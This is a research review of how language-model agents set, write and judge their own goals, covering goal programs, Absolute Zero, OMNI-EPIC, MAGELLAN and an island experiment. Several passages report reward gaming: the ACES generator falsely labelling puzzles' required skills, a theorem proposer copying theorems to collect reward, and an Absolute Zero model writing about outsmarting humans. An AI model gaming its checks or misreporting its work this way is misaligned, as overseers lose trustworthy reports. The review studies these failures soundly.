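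One objection is that an agent that takes its goals from a corpus inherits the corpus's limits. Colas and colleagues raise a version of this. Culture can speed up a search, for example by suggesting that knives are usually in kitchens, but it can also end a search too early. In their example from astronomy, cultural support for an Earth-centred model delayed acceptance of the Sun-centred one. They also warn that language models pass on falsehoods and harmful biases. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* found that the models don't necessarily choose goals as people would.

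They argue that agents should be able to test what they have inherited. An agent with a body can run experiments, and it should be able to use the results to edit and extend its language model. But in ELLM and LMA3, the language model stays fixed while the agent learns, so the model that never suggested a wooden pickaxe still won't suggest one unless the prompt changes.

A fixed model with a limit on the length of its output has a closed goal space, but that space can still be very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^47 strings of ten words, and even the sensible ones are more than any agent could pursue. A more practical concern than the number of goals is that the model will keep proposing the same familiar kinds.

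### Agents that write and judge their own goals

More recent systems let a language model choose the goal, pursue it and decide whether it has succeeded. Nachkov and colleagues describe an agent that writes a goal before it starts any task. If a user has given it a task, it may refine or replace it. Otherwise, it proposes its own. It also keeps files from one run to the next, so earlier work can influence later goals.

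The island experiment in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran for much longer. The researchers gave a commercial coding assistant a simulated body on an island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left it for 30 hours. The main experiment consisted of 13 separate runs with Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent received the position and shape of every object as text, and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The island reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. It had no assigned task, though its starting instructions described it as curious and easily bored.

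The agents set themselves many goals in words. One spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. It later spent much of its time laying out patterns, including a sundial and several constellations. Another surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.

These goals suggest that the corpus has a strong influence. Basketball, bowling and Orion all come from human culture, and many activities recurred across the 13 agents. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) similarly found over 18 runs that agents without a task showed patterns specific to the underlying model. But some of what the island agents learned could hardly have come from a corpus. The agents found that a hard impact from the rock creates new cubes, and some discovered an effective technique that the island's designers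 didn't know was possible. Pursuing a familiar goal can lead to discoveries like these, which make new goals achievable.

Being able to write any goal in English didn't let the agents achieve every goal. Twelve of the 13 agents recorded a technique that combines jumping with moving. The other agent never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours and spent most of its time making patterns on the ground. Eight agents reached the island's highest point.

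The agents also had to judge their own results, and they sometimes misjudged them. One recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed, then found this was false when it tried again at a greater height. In tests after the 30 hours, removing a false belief from an agent's notes improved its performance. An agent can correct its notes even though its underlying model stays the same, which is a modest version of the editing that Colas and colleagues called for. But it has to repeat the experiment to notice the error, and agents rarely deleted what they had written.

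The variety of these goals is hard to measure. The researchers had a language model sort the agents' behaviour into a fixed list of activities and counted how many different ones each agent tried. They acknowledge that the list limits how much variety they can detect. The count would eventually level off even if the agents kept inventing new things to do, since a heart and a sailboat made of cubes may both fall under the same heading. Counting LMA3's 9,000 descriptions has the opposite problem, because every new wording of an old goal raises the total.

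## What does writing goals as executable code add?

A judge has to interpret a sentence before it can decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. A computer can run a program without interpreting anything, so a goal can also be a small program that takes a trajectory and returns a score. On the board with three blocks, this program expresses the goal "red moved exactly twice before blue first moved":

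```
def goal(trajectory):
    red_moves = 0
    for move in trajectory:
        if move.block == "blue":
            return 1 if red_moves == 2 else 0
        if move.block == "red":
            red_moves = red_moves + 1
    return 0
```

The program goes through the moves in order and counts the red ones. It stops at the first blue move and returns 1 if the count is two and 0 otherwise. The last line makes the goal fail if blue never moves, a case the sentence leaves open. If that line instead returned 1 for a count of two, the agent could succeed by moving red twice and then moving only green.

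Like other goals about the route, this one can't be expressed as a target state or a predicate about the final arrangement. But it isn't hard to reach, since an agent that makes ten random moves meets it about 12.5% of the time.

### What a program can refer to

The loop and the counter let a goal depend on order and number. Programs can also call one another, so an agent that has written this goal can combine it with a second program that checks whether red ended in a corner. A program without random steps always gives the same trajectory the same score.

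Writing goals as code also lets an agent define its own predicates. For example, two blocks touch when the difference between their rows and the difference between their columns add up to one. A program that can read the blocks' cells can define "touching" in one line, whereas XLand's designers had to supply each relation in advance. The agent's goals are still limited by the variables the trajectory records. If the blocks differed in weight and the trajectory didn't record weights, no program could check whether the agent had moved the heaviest block first.

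The program above needs a variable that names the block in each move. A simulator can supply one, but a robot with a camera needs a separate system to recognise the blocks. If that system couldn't tell green from blue, the program would run without an error and return an exact score for the wrong events. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey methods that score a robot's progress on a task. They conclude that goals written as programs work best in simulators and instrumented environments. In real settings, the relevant variables are often noisy, incomplete or missing.

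The policy may also need extra information. The arrangement of the blocks doesn't show how often red has moved, so the agent must remember the count or record it on the board, for example by moving red to one corner and then to another. A designer can help by turning the program into a small state machine, called a reward machine, that runs alongside the agent. For this goal, five states are enough: no red moves so far, one, two, success and failure. The policy can take the machine's current state as an input.

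Code also makes part of hindsight relabelling easier, because the agent can run any goal program on any stored trajectory to check whether the trajectory satisfies it. To find a program that the trajectory satisfies, the agent could try every program in a library or ask a language model to write a new one.

In principle, code can express every goal on the board, because a program can list the outcomes it accepts. In practice, an agent writes short programs, which can express only a tiny fraction of these goals. There are fewer than 2^8,000 programs shorter than 1,000 bytes, compared with 2^970,200 yes-or-no goals about the final arrangement. Most of those goals have no program much shorter than 121 kilobytes. The goals with short programs follow some rule, and probably include most of the goals a person would care about.

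### Ninety-eight games in a child's bedroom

A designer can offer the agent either a domain-specific language (a small programming language built for one purpose) or a general-purpose language such as Python. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, used a domain-specific language to study the goals that people invent. They built a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked people online to explore it and make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They then translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a language adapted from one for robot planning.

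Each program has a section on how to play and another on scoring, and may also include instructions for setting up the room or ending the game. Expressions such as "once" and "hold" specify how long a condition has to last. In one participant's game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

The games shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures, ignoring which objects they mentioned. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, though exactly half of the 126 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects, proposing games that involved throwing balls or stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

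The language fits these games well partly because Davidson and colleagues revised it as they translated the games into it. They also left out two games that were too complex to model and several that were unclear or broke the rules of the experiment. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write an aim such as "I want to do well in school" as a program.

To generate new games, they first trained a function that scores how human-like a program is:

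f(g) = θ · φ(g).

Here φ(g) is a list of 89 features of game g, such as its length and whether people in the experiment had ever satisfied its conditions, and θ is a list of learned weights. For each human game, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies by deleting a random piece of the program and growing a random replacement. They chose the weights to minimise

−log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σ exp f(g⁻) ) ],

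where g⁺ is a human game and the sum runs over damaged games g⁻. This loss is small when the human game scores well above the damaged ones.

MAP-Elites, an evolutionary search, then looked for programs with high scores. It kept an archive of 2,000 cells, each for a different combination of features, such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking a game involved. At each step, the search picked a stored game at random and either changed part of it or crossed it with another. The new game entered the archive if its cell was empty or if it scored higher than the game already in it. The search began with random programs and never copied a human game directly, although the human games had shaped the scoring function.

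Human games occupied only 47 of the 2,000 cells. To test whether the generated games were good, Davidson and colleagues had 100 other people rate 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same cells and 30 generated games from cells without a human example. The raters didn't know which games were which.

Generated games from the same cells as human games got ratings similar to theirs on all seven questions, which included how understandable, fun, creative and human-like the games were. People found generated games from cells without a human example harder to understand, less fun to play or watch and less human-like, though not significantly less creative. In the statistical model of the ratings, human games scored 1.40 units higher on human-likeness than these games and 0.20 units higher than the generated games from shared cells.

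Davidson and colleagues call the games from shared cells indistinguishable from human ones, but the smaller gap has a standard error of 0.27, so the true difference could be as large as about 0.7. The other comparison probably overstates the quality of the generator's games, because it omits the ten lowest-scoring games from cells without a human example. Davidson and colleagues excluded them because their scores were so far below those of the other groups.

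The weaker games often combined sensible parts that didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks. The scoring function favours typical games, and games with higher scores tended to be rated less creative. A language can therefore express far more goals than a generator trained on 98 examples can propose well.

The experiment tests which goals a program can express and a generator can propose. The researchers ran some of the programs on recordings of people playing, but no learning agent played these games, so the experiment provides no evidence about what an agent could learn to do. The goal space is also closed because the vocabulary is fixed, although the number of programs is unlimited. A follow-up, *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea to objectives that people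 made up in a physics game.

### Tasks written in Python

Python has no fixed list of relations, and a language model can write it. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, use language models to write both the goal and the world in which an agent pursues it. Their system goes through the following steps:

1. One model reads descriptions of similar earlier tasks, including failures, and writes a new task in English.
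2. Another turns it into Python code that builds the scene, simulates its moving parts, gives rewards and decides when an episode ends. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. A further model discards the task if it seems uninteresting compared with earlier ones.
4. A simulated robot with six actions practises the task, starting from a policy that already solved a similar one.
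5. A separate generated function checks whether the robot has succeeded. After a failure, the system can revise the task, for example by making the scene simpler, and try again.

The reward function and the success check serve different purposes. If the task is to run forward, the check may only test whether the robot has passed a certain line, while the reward may give credit for speed and a natural running motion to help the robot learn. Faldor and colleagues argue that the check is harder to exploit because the robot doesn't train on it. However, a model that misinterprets the task may write the same mistake into both functions.

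To show how varied the tasks could become, the researchers ran 200 rounds without training a robot and assumed it would have succeeded each time. Starting from three descriptions, the system wrote tasks with moving platforms, levers and objects to deliver, none of which appeared in the originals. This run tests what the system can propose and turn into working code, but not what a robot can learn.

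Five shorter runs included training. In one of them, the robot passed the check on 16 tasks and failed on 6. When the robot couldn't push a box onto a moving platform, the system responded by leaving pushing out of later tasks with platforms. The system trained a separate policy for each task, so no single policy learned them all.

The generated checks were often wrong, or at least debatable. In a study with 50 people, their verdicts matched human judgement 72.7% of the time. This rate doesn't separate missed successes from false ones, and only false ones would let the system build on skills the robot doesn't have. In the text-based kitchen, LMA3's judge matched human labels about 91% of the time, but that test was easier because the judge could read a complete record of what the agent did. The comparison shows that a precise program can easily check the wrong condition, but not that judges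 are better than code.

A judge may give different verdicts on the same trajectory, while a faulty check accepts the same wrong outcome every time, so an agent that trains on it can learn to produce that outcome reliably. But a person can read the check and fix it, which is harder to do with a judge.

OMNI-EPIC writes new worlds, so the finite count of goals on the board no longer limits it in the same way. The count holds only for a fixed board, and a generated world can contain outcomes that were impossible in the previous one. In the experiments, though, the designers still fixed the robot, its six actions and its sensors, and all the code had to run in a single physics simulator, PyBullet. Faldor and colleagues accept that this keeps their system from generating every possible environment, and they propose letting it modify simulators or write its own.

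### One agent, many reward programs

*Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Pourcel, Carta and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the autotelic loop. A language model writes goals as reward functions for a single goal-conditioned agent, guided by estimates of how difficult and learnable the goals are. The agent then practises the goals on which it is making the most progress. This system produced a higher proportion of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to a goal-conditioned agent. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary, so the result only suggests that generating goals for a particular learner works better.

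Code also makes it possible to build difficult goals from easier ones. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann and Amadori, 2026) describes a growing archive of Python programs, each containing a condition for success and a list of prerequisites, which are earlier programs in the archive. A program for opening a locked chest, for example, might call an earlier one for fetching the key. As the agent acts, the program uses the current state to select the next prerequisite and rewards the agent for completing each one. An agent that can already fetch the key then only has to learn to open the lock.

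Language models write these programs from the environment's source code, which gives them direct access to its variables. This removes much of the engineering but limits the method to environments whose code is available.

### Puzzles that come with labels

A Python programming puzzle is a particularly simple goal program. It returns True when it receives a correct answer and False otherwise. For example, a puzzle might check whether a whole number x satisfies x * x % 100 == 76, which is true when its square ends in 76. One answer is 24, since 24² = 576.

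*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACES, a system that sets itself the goal of writing varied and difficult puzzles. A language model labels each puzzle with the programming skills it requires, such as string manipulation. ACES picks a combination of skills, shows a model some earlier puzzles and asks it for a hard one that requires that combination. It measures difficulty by how often another model, Llama-3-70B, fails to solve the puzzle. Across 11 code-writing models, the resulting puzzles were on average three times as challenging as those in existing benchmarks.

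ACES therefore has two goal spaces. The puzzles are goals for any program that tries to solve them, and because they are written in Python, they can contain almost anything. The system's own goals are combinations of skills from a fixed list. Ten skills, each either present or absent, would give only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations.

The labels were also a weak point. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found unintended shortcuts, describes an experiment in which ACES started with only three puzzles. The generator began to produce puzzles with false claims about the skills they required, and the labelling model labelled them accordingly. The archive filled with what looked like a wide range of sophisticated problems. Running a puzzle's code can show whether an answer is correct, but not whether the puzzle requires a particular skill, such as dynamic programming.

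### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids labels by using only questions that can be answered by running a program. Its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), is a language model that alternates between writing tasks as proposer and attempting them as solver. Training improves it in both roles.

Each task involves a program p, an input i and the output o = p(i). Suppose the program adds up the two largest numbers in a list. For the input [3, 9, 4], it returns 13. AZR can turn this program into three types of task:

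| Type | What the solver receives | What it must produce | How AZR checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 9, 4] | The output, 13 | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and 13 | An input that gives 13, such as [6, 7] | Runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Half of a set of inputs and outputs, with a description | A program that fits them | Runs the new program on the other half |

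For deduction and abduction, AZR gives the proposer some earlier tasks, and the proposer must write a different program and input. For induction, AZR gives it an existing program, and it must write more inputs and a description. In each case, a Python executor runs the code to get the outputs. It discards programs that produce errors or use forbidden packages, and runs the rest twice to check that the output stays the same. This can't prove that a program is deterministic, but it catches most of the obviously nondeterministic ones. AZR stores every valid task in memory and can use it as an example for later proposals.

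The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, AZR has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates its average success rate, r̄:

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875 when one attempt succeeds, 0.125 when seven succeed, and 0 when all or none succeed. Badly formatted responses incur a penalty in both roles.

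Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards moderate difficulty the most, but the formula favours tasks that are fairly hard. If the solver has a chance p of success on each of n independent attempts, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. With 64 attempts, it is highest when the solver succeeds about 6% of the time, because the solver is more likely to get a very hard task right at least once.

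### Results without a set of problems

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model already good at programming. They gave it one program to start from, which returns its input unchanged, and no human-written problems after that. The model's average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, although it practiced only on code tasks. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 human-written problems.

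That comparison depends on the starting model. The earlier system started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, and when AZR started from the same version, it scored 46.8, while the earlier system scored 48.6. Models trained on mathematics problems also still scored higher than AZR in mathematics in several cases. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a huge amount of human text and code. What a model has learned beforehand seems to matter a lot. The overall gain was 5.7 points for a coder model with 3 billion parameters and 13.2 for one with 14 billion, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2.

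In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training the model to choose good programs for its tasks mattered less than the three task types the researchers had chosen. The overall score fell from 46.8 to 45.4 when they trained the solver but only prompted the proposer, to 43.8 when they removed induction tasks, and to 43.3 when they kept only deduction tasks.

Although AZR trained on code puzzles, Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama version occasionally wrote disturbing passages about other subjects in its reasoning, including one about an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This aim wasn't a goal in the sense of the autotelic loop, because AZR had no function that scored it. The researchers still take it as a reason for human oversight of such systems.

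### Three task types and any program

AZR's goal space is closed by the strict definition, because the designers' choices determine in advance which tasks belong to it. They fixed the three types of task, the programming language and the rule for comparing answers, and a valid task has to be deterministic and fit within the length that the model can write. The goals "count to N" are closed in the same way, even though nobody lists the numbers.

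However, a program can define a concept that the designers never considered. A proposer with a fixed vocabulary of relations can only recombine them, whereas AZR's proposer can write a new function, name it and build a task around it. Zhao and colleagues saw tasks ranging from string manipulation to finding the area of a triangle from its sides. In Taylor's terms, the programming language already covers all of these tasks, but some could introduce a concept new to the system.

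AZR's solver can only predict an output, find an input or write a program that fits some examples. AZR can't set itself the task of making a program faster or proving that a function never returns zero, because neither is one of these three types of task. Adding such tasks would require a new way of checking answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a future system might learn the step that turns a proposal into a valid task, which would let it add its own types.

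Doing so would give up part of what makes AZR's scores reliable. AZR runs a program and stores the output as the correct answer, so the proposer can't get it wrong. OMNI-EPIC lets the model write the check as well, which allows far more kinds of goal, but about a quarter of its verdicts disagreed with people's. At present, systems with exact scores tend to fix the type of question, while those with a wider range of goals tend to let the model decide what counts as success.

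### What came after Absolute Zero

Work from 2026 has taken both routes. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a model writes questions about videos but has to choose one of a fixed set of criteria, and the chosen criterion determines the correct answer. The system checks questions and answers by running code, without a judge. It also requires the solver to give the times of the events that support its answer, because a model can often guess a multiple-choice answer from a few frames.

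*Explorer-Zero* (2026) gives the proposer more freedom. The proposer acts in an environment where its actions have lasting effects, then writes a task and the checks on the environment's state that decide whether the solver has completed it. Such a system can generate long, multi-step tasks whose instructions and tests people would otherwise have to write. *SPADE* (2026) also moves this kind of training into synthetic environments made of executable code.

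Another problem with AZR is that two tasks of equal difficulty may not be equally useful. *CompassPlay* (2026) therefore changes the proposer's reward. It calculates how training on a proposed task would change the solver's parameters, calculates the same for a set of reference problems, and rewards the proposer when the two changes point in a similar direction. In the coding experiments, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw.

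The paper also provides a second test of AZR. Averaged over three runs, AZR scored 56.9% on coding tasks similar to those it practised, compared with 55.0% in a single run that trained only the solver. In mathematics, AZR scored 47.7% and the solver-only run scored 48.0%. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that training the proposer helps a little at most. CompassPlay improved on AZR by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The gain in mathematics is less certain because CompassPlay's scores there varied considerably between runs (a standard deviation of 2.9 points).

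The new reward also gives the designer more influence over the goals. AZR rewards its proposer for any task that is difficult but solvable, while CompassPlay rewards its proposer for tasks that would help with the 32 reference problems. The proposer can still write the same set of programs, but the designer has changed which ones it is likely to write.

In another experiment, the proposer wrote theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It was given a theorem that the solver had already proved, and was rewarded for new theorems whose proofs would train the solver in a similar direction. The easiest way to get the reward was to copy the original. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, and many differed only in their names. With AZR's reward for difficulty, the share of near-copies fell below 1% by round 40. Multiplying the new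 reward by a measure of how much the wording had changed also suppressed the copying.

### Exact scores for the wrong thing

The Lean checker worked correctly throughout, since a renamed theorem is still a theorem with a valid proof. The researchers wanted new theorems, but at first the reward didn't require them. More generally, Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey that a generated reward program can be precise as an implementation and still not match the intended behaviour if the available variables leave out something important about the task.

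This can happen even when all the variables are available. Suppose someone wants an agent on the board to tidy the red block before it touches the blue one, and writes the program at the start of this section because tidying red usually takes two moves. The agent could score 1 by moving red to another cell, moving it straight back and then picking up blue. Also requiring red to end in a new cell would rule this out, but the agent could then leave red one cell away from where it started.

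Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than careless programming. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reducing every goal to a reward function is insufficient, both for people who specify goals to machines and for autotelic agents that propose their own. A program that returns a single number can record that red moved twice, but not why anyone wanted it to. An agent that writes its own programs has the same problem unless it keeps some other description of what it was trying to achieve. OMNI-EPIC stores an English description of every task alongside its code, which allowed people to notice when the two disagreed.

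## Which limit does an agent meet first in practice?

Sentences and programs can express far more goals than any agent will attempt. The variety of an agent's goals also depends on how it chooses among them, what it can learn to do, which goals its language model tends to propose, and what its environment allows. Any of these can limit the agent long before it runs out of goals to express.

### Choosing among 25,000 goals

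Many agents decide what to practise by learning progress, the change in their success rate on a goal. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as the improvement that the next k episodes of training will bring:

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g),

where P_t(g) is the probability that the agent reaches goal g after t episodes of training. The agent can't know its future success rate, so it uses its past improvement, P_t(g) − P_{t−k}(g), as an estimate. Like DECSTR, MAGELLAN takes the absolute value, so that forgetting also counts.

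Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 20% to 50% on one goal, falls from 80% to 60% on a second, and stays at 95% on a third and at 0% on a fourth. Its absolute learning progress on these goals is 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0. If the agent samples goals in proportion to these numbers, it spends 60% of its practice on the first goal and 40% on the second. It skips the third, where it has little left to learn, and the fourth, which may be impossible or may just need more practice.

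With many goals, even past progress is hard to estimate. The agent could stop training to test itself, but trying each of 25,000 goals once takes 25,000 episodes. It could instead record its successes on each goal, but practice on one goal often helps with others, and the records would not reflect this. If researchers know beforehand which goals are similar, they can group them by hand and track progress by group.

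The agent in MAGELLAN is Flan-T5, a small language model with 248 million parameters. MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the model on the outcomes of recent episodes to estimate the probability that the agent will reach a given goal. It also keeps older versions of this predictor and calculates absolute learning progress from the difference between the old and new predictions. Because the predictor learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, success on one goal also changes its predictions for related goals that the agent hasn't practised.

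Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text world with furniture, plants, herbivores and carnivores. A goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with a starting scene. The lion goal is impossible if the scene has no water, because the agent needs water to obtain plants. There are about 20 million possible and impossible goals in total, and the main training run used 25,000 of them. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping something, 3.2% growing plants, 0.7% growing herbivores and 0.1% (about 25 goals) growing carnivores.

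Each run lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal, and the researchers used eight random seeds. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groupings that reached at least 90% success in every category. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal never mastered the carnivore goals. A method with expert groupings learned faster than MAGELLAN, but experts had given it groups that matched Little-Zoo's hidden categories, including one that contained all the impossible goals.

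This help mattered most when the agent had no progress to follow. At one point, an agent had mastered grasping and growing plants but showed no learning progress on any goal, so it had to try goals at random to find the next learnable ones. A goal drawn at random from all 25,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a carnivore goal, but choosing one of the five expert groups first raises the chance to 1 in 5.

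Little-Zoo is a large space of goals expressed in language, but it is fixed in advance. The agent chooses among combinations that the designers supplied and never writes a new goal. Gaven and colleagues describe the space as "evolving" because in another experiment they replaced all the training goals with goals the agent hadn't seen. But they made this change themselves, and the new goals came from the same world. MAGELLAN therefore shows that better selection can help an agent master more of a closed space, but not that the agent can extend the space. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising their findings to real-world open-ended learning, because they used small language models in a controlled environment.

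### Filtering out more of the same

Learning progress can show which goals an agent is able to learn, but not which are worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways and never moves on to anything else.

OMNI adds a language model as a filter. The model takes a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent already does well, and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The system calculates each task's sampling weight from its learning progress and multiplies the weight by 0.001 if the model labels the task boring. For example, if 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all show the same progress, the boring ones take up 86% of practice without the filter and about 0.6% with it.

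Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, the game similar to Minecraft that ELLM also used. They included 15 interesting tasks from the game itself, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible to complete. The boring tasks were repetitions, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. In the median of ten runs, an agent guided by learning progress alone learned 55 tasks, including 9 interesting ones, while OMNI's agent learned 82, including 14 interesting ones. Most of the extra tasks were therefore boring ones, which OMNI's agent had hardly practised. It presumably learned them because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect more of it.

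OMNI's filter worked well here, but boring tasks were easy to tell from interesting ones. Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were boring and gave the language model examples of how to choose. The model did about as well as an oracle they built for comparison. The results were similar in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, where the agent learned eight tasks with OMNI and four with learning progress alone.

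In a third experiment, GPT-4 proposed new tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and wrote the conditions for success in code. The code could require any number of conditions in any order, so the task space was infinite, although every task had to use the simulator's objects and properties. The agent learned 13 tasks, this time with a success rate above 60%. An agent guided by learning progress alone learned two, but it chose among random tasks with up to ten steps, most of which were too hard. The experiment shows that GPT-4 proposed more learnable tasks than a random generator, but it doesn't separate the benefit of interesting tasks from that of easier ones.

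Zhang and colleagues also warn against training a task generator to satisfy the filter, because the generator could learn to write tasks that the language model labels interesting but people don't find interesting. They suggest using human feedback to correct the model.

### Six potions

OMNI assumes that language models have learned what people find interesting. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* compares the goals that models and people choose in a small game. On each turn, the player chooses one of six potions as a goal and selects two or four ingredients in order, depending on the potion. The game then shows whether the recipe was right. After 144 turns, players take a surprise test on all six potions.

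The paper compares 175 people with five models that played a text version 50 times each. One of the models, Centaur, had extra training on data from psychology experiments. Nobody gained anything by learning more than one recipe. To measure how evenly players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy,

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i,

where p_i is the share of turns on which a player chose potion i. With six potions, the maximum is ln 6 ≈ 1.79. The exponential of H, the measure of variety used for LMA3's goals, gives the equivalent number of equally popular goals.

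| Player | Average entropy | Equivalent number of goals | Correct while choosing freely | Correct on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 5.3 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 4.5 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 4.1 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 1.2 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 1.1 | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing it. This gave it a high score during free choice but only 22% on the test, not much more than the 17% a player would get by knowing one recipe in six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was equally repetitive but rarely found the recipe, and its favourite potion was the first on the list in all 50 runs.

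The models differed from one another as much as they did from people. When the researchers prompted Gemini to reason step by step, its entropy rose to 1.70, no longer significantly different from people's. The same prompt lowered GPT-5's entropy to 0.04. Asking models to act like the human participants helped little, and replacing the potions and ingredients with invented words did not remove the main differences.

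The experiment offered only six potions, so it can't show which goals a model would invent. But because every player saw the same six goals, a lack of available goals can't explain why GPT-5 kept choosing one. The researchers tested 2025 models and caution that newer ones may behave differently. They also note that matching people's choices isn't always desirable.

### Left to choose their own tasks

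Nachkov and colleagues gave much more freedom to an agent built on Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model. The agent could set itself any task in English, run code, and read and write files. Left to choose its own tasks over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a temperature converter, and programs to check for leap years, prime numbers and palindromes. It also wrote several programs to check for perfect squares. The agent completed its chosen tasks well, but Nachkov and colleagues observe that such tasks are common in language models' training data.

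Some of the repetition came from poor record-keeping. If the agent didn't save a note that it had finished a task, it often set the same task again in the next run. Saving the task, the action and the outcome together led to the most varied tasks. Users could also ask for something new, but the agent didn't save their requests, so the effect soon wore off.

Nachkov and colleagues observed that an agent can have an almost unlimited choice of tasks and still pick familiar ones. They didn't count tasks or compare models, so their experiment can't show how often this happens or how much of it is due to the training data.

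*Is this machine playing?* compares models in its island experiment, which ran 13 agents with Claude Opus 4.7, five with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6. All of them had the same island, starting instructions and 30 hours. The Opus agents built towers, invented sports and laid out patterns, while the other agents did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing their notes.

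The models may not explain all of the difference, because each ran in a different coding assistant. But the instruction to be curious doesn't seem to explain the variety of the Claude agents' activities, because five more Claude agents ran without it and the range of their activities was not clearly different.

Whenever one of these agents stopped, a program told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The researchers also restarted each session every hour, because agents in earlier runs had become less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. The experiment therefore shows that some agents can find varied things to do without an assigned task, but not that they would keep doing so without the prompts and restarts.

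### Competence and the environment

An agent's goals also depend on what it believes it can do. The one Claude agent that never got onto a raised platform had recorded as "verified" that jumping raised it by only about two centimetres, and advised itself that "Climbing is a dead end". This false belief confined its goals to ground level, where it still made a different pattern in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

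Learning a technique can have the opposite effect. The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for two towers of five blocks, but agents that know how to make more cubes by throwing the rock can build more towers. When the researchers asked one such agent to build as many as possible, it averaged six. After they deleted every mention of the technique from its notes, it averaged two. The two-tower limit was therefore partly due to what the agent knew, not just to the environment.

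Other limits came from the environment. The island reset every hour, so no agent could complete a structure that took longer than that to build. The goals LMA3 set itself all involved preparing a meal, perhaps because its kitchen offered little else. OMNI-EPIC avoids this problem by writing new worlds. The most direct test would be to give the same agent a richer world and measure whether its goals became more varied, but MAGELLAN, OMNI and the island experiment don't include this test.

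### Which limit came first?

Researchers can find the first limit by loosening one constraint at a time and leaving the others unchanged. If a better selector lets the agent reach more goals in the same world, selection was limiting it. If nothing changes, some other limit probably came first.

| Study | What the researchers changed | First limit it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Gaven and colleagues | How the agent chose among fixed goals | Selection |
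| Zhang and colleagues, Crafter and BabyAI | Whether a language model filtered the tasks | Selection |
| Zhang and colleagues, kitchen | Who proposed new tasks | The difficulty of the proposed tasks |
| *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* | Which model or person chose | Selection, for GPT-5 and Qwen3 |
| Nachkov and colleagues | Prompts and memory, informally | Proposing habits and memory |
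| *Is this machine playing?* | The model, its coding assistant and its notes | Habits for GPT-5.5 and Kimi, a false belief for one Claude agent |

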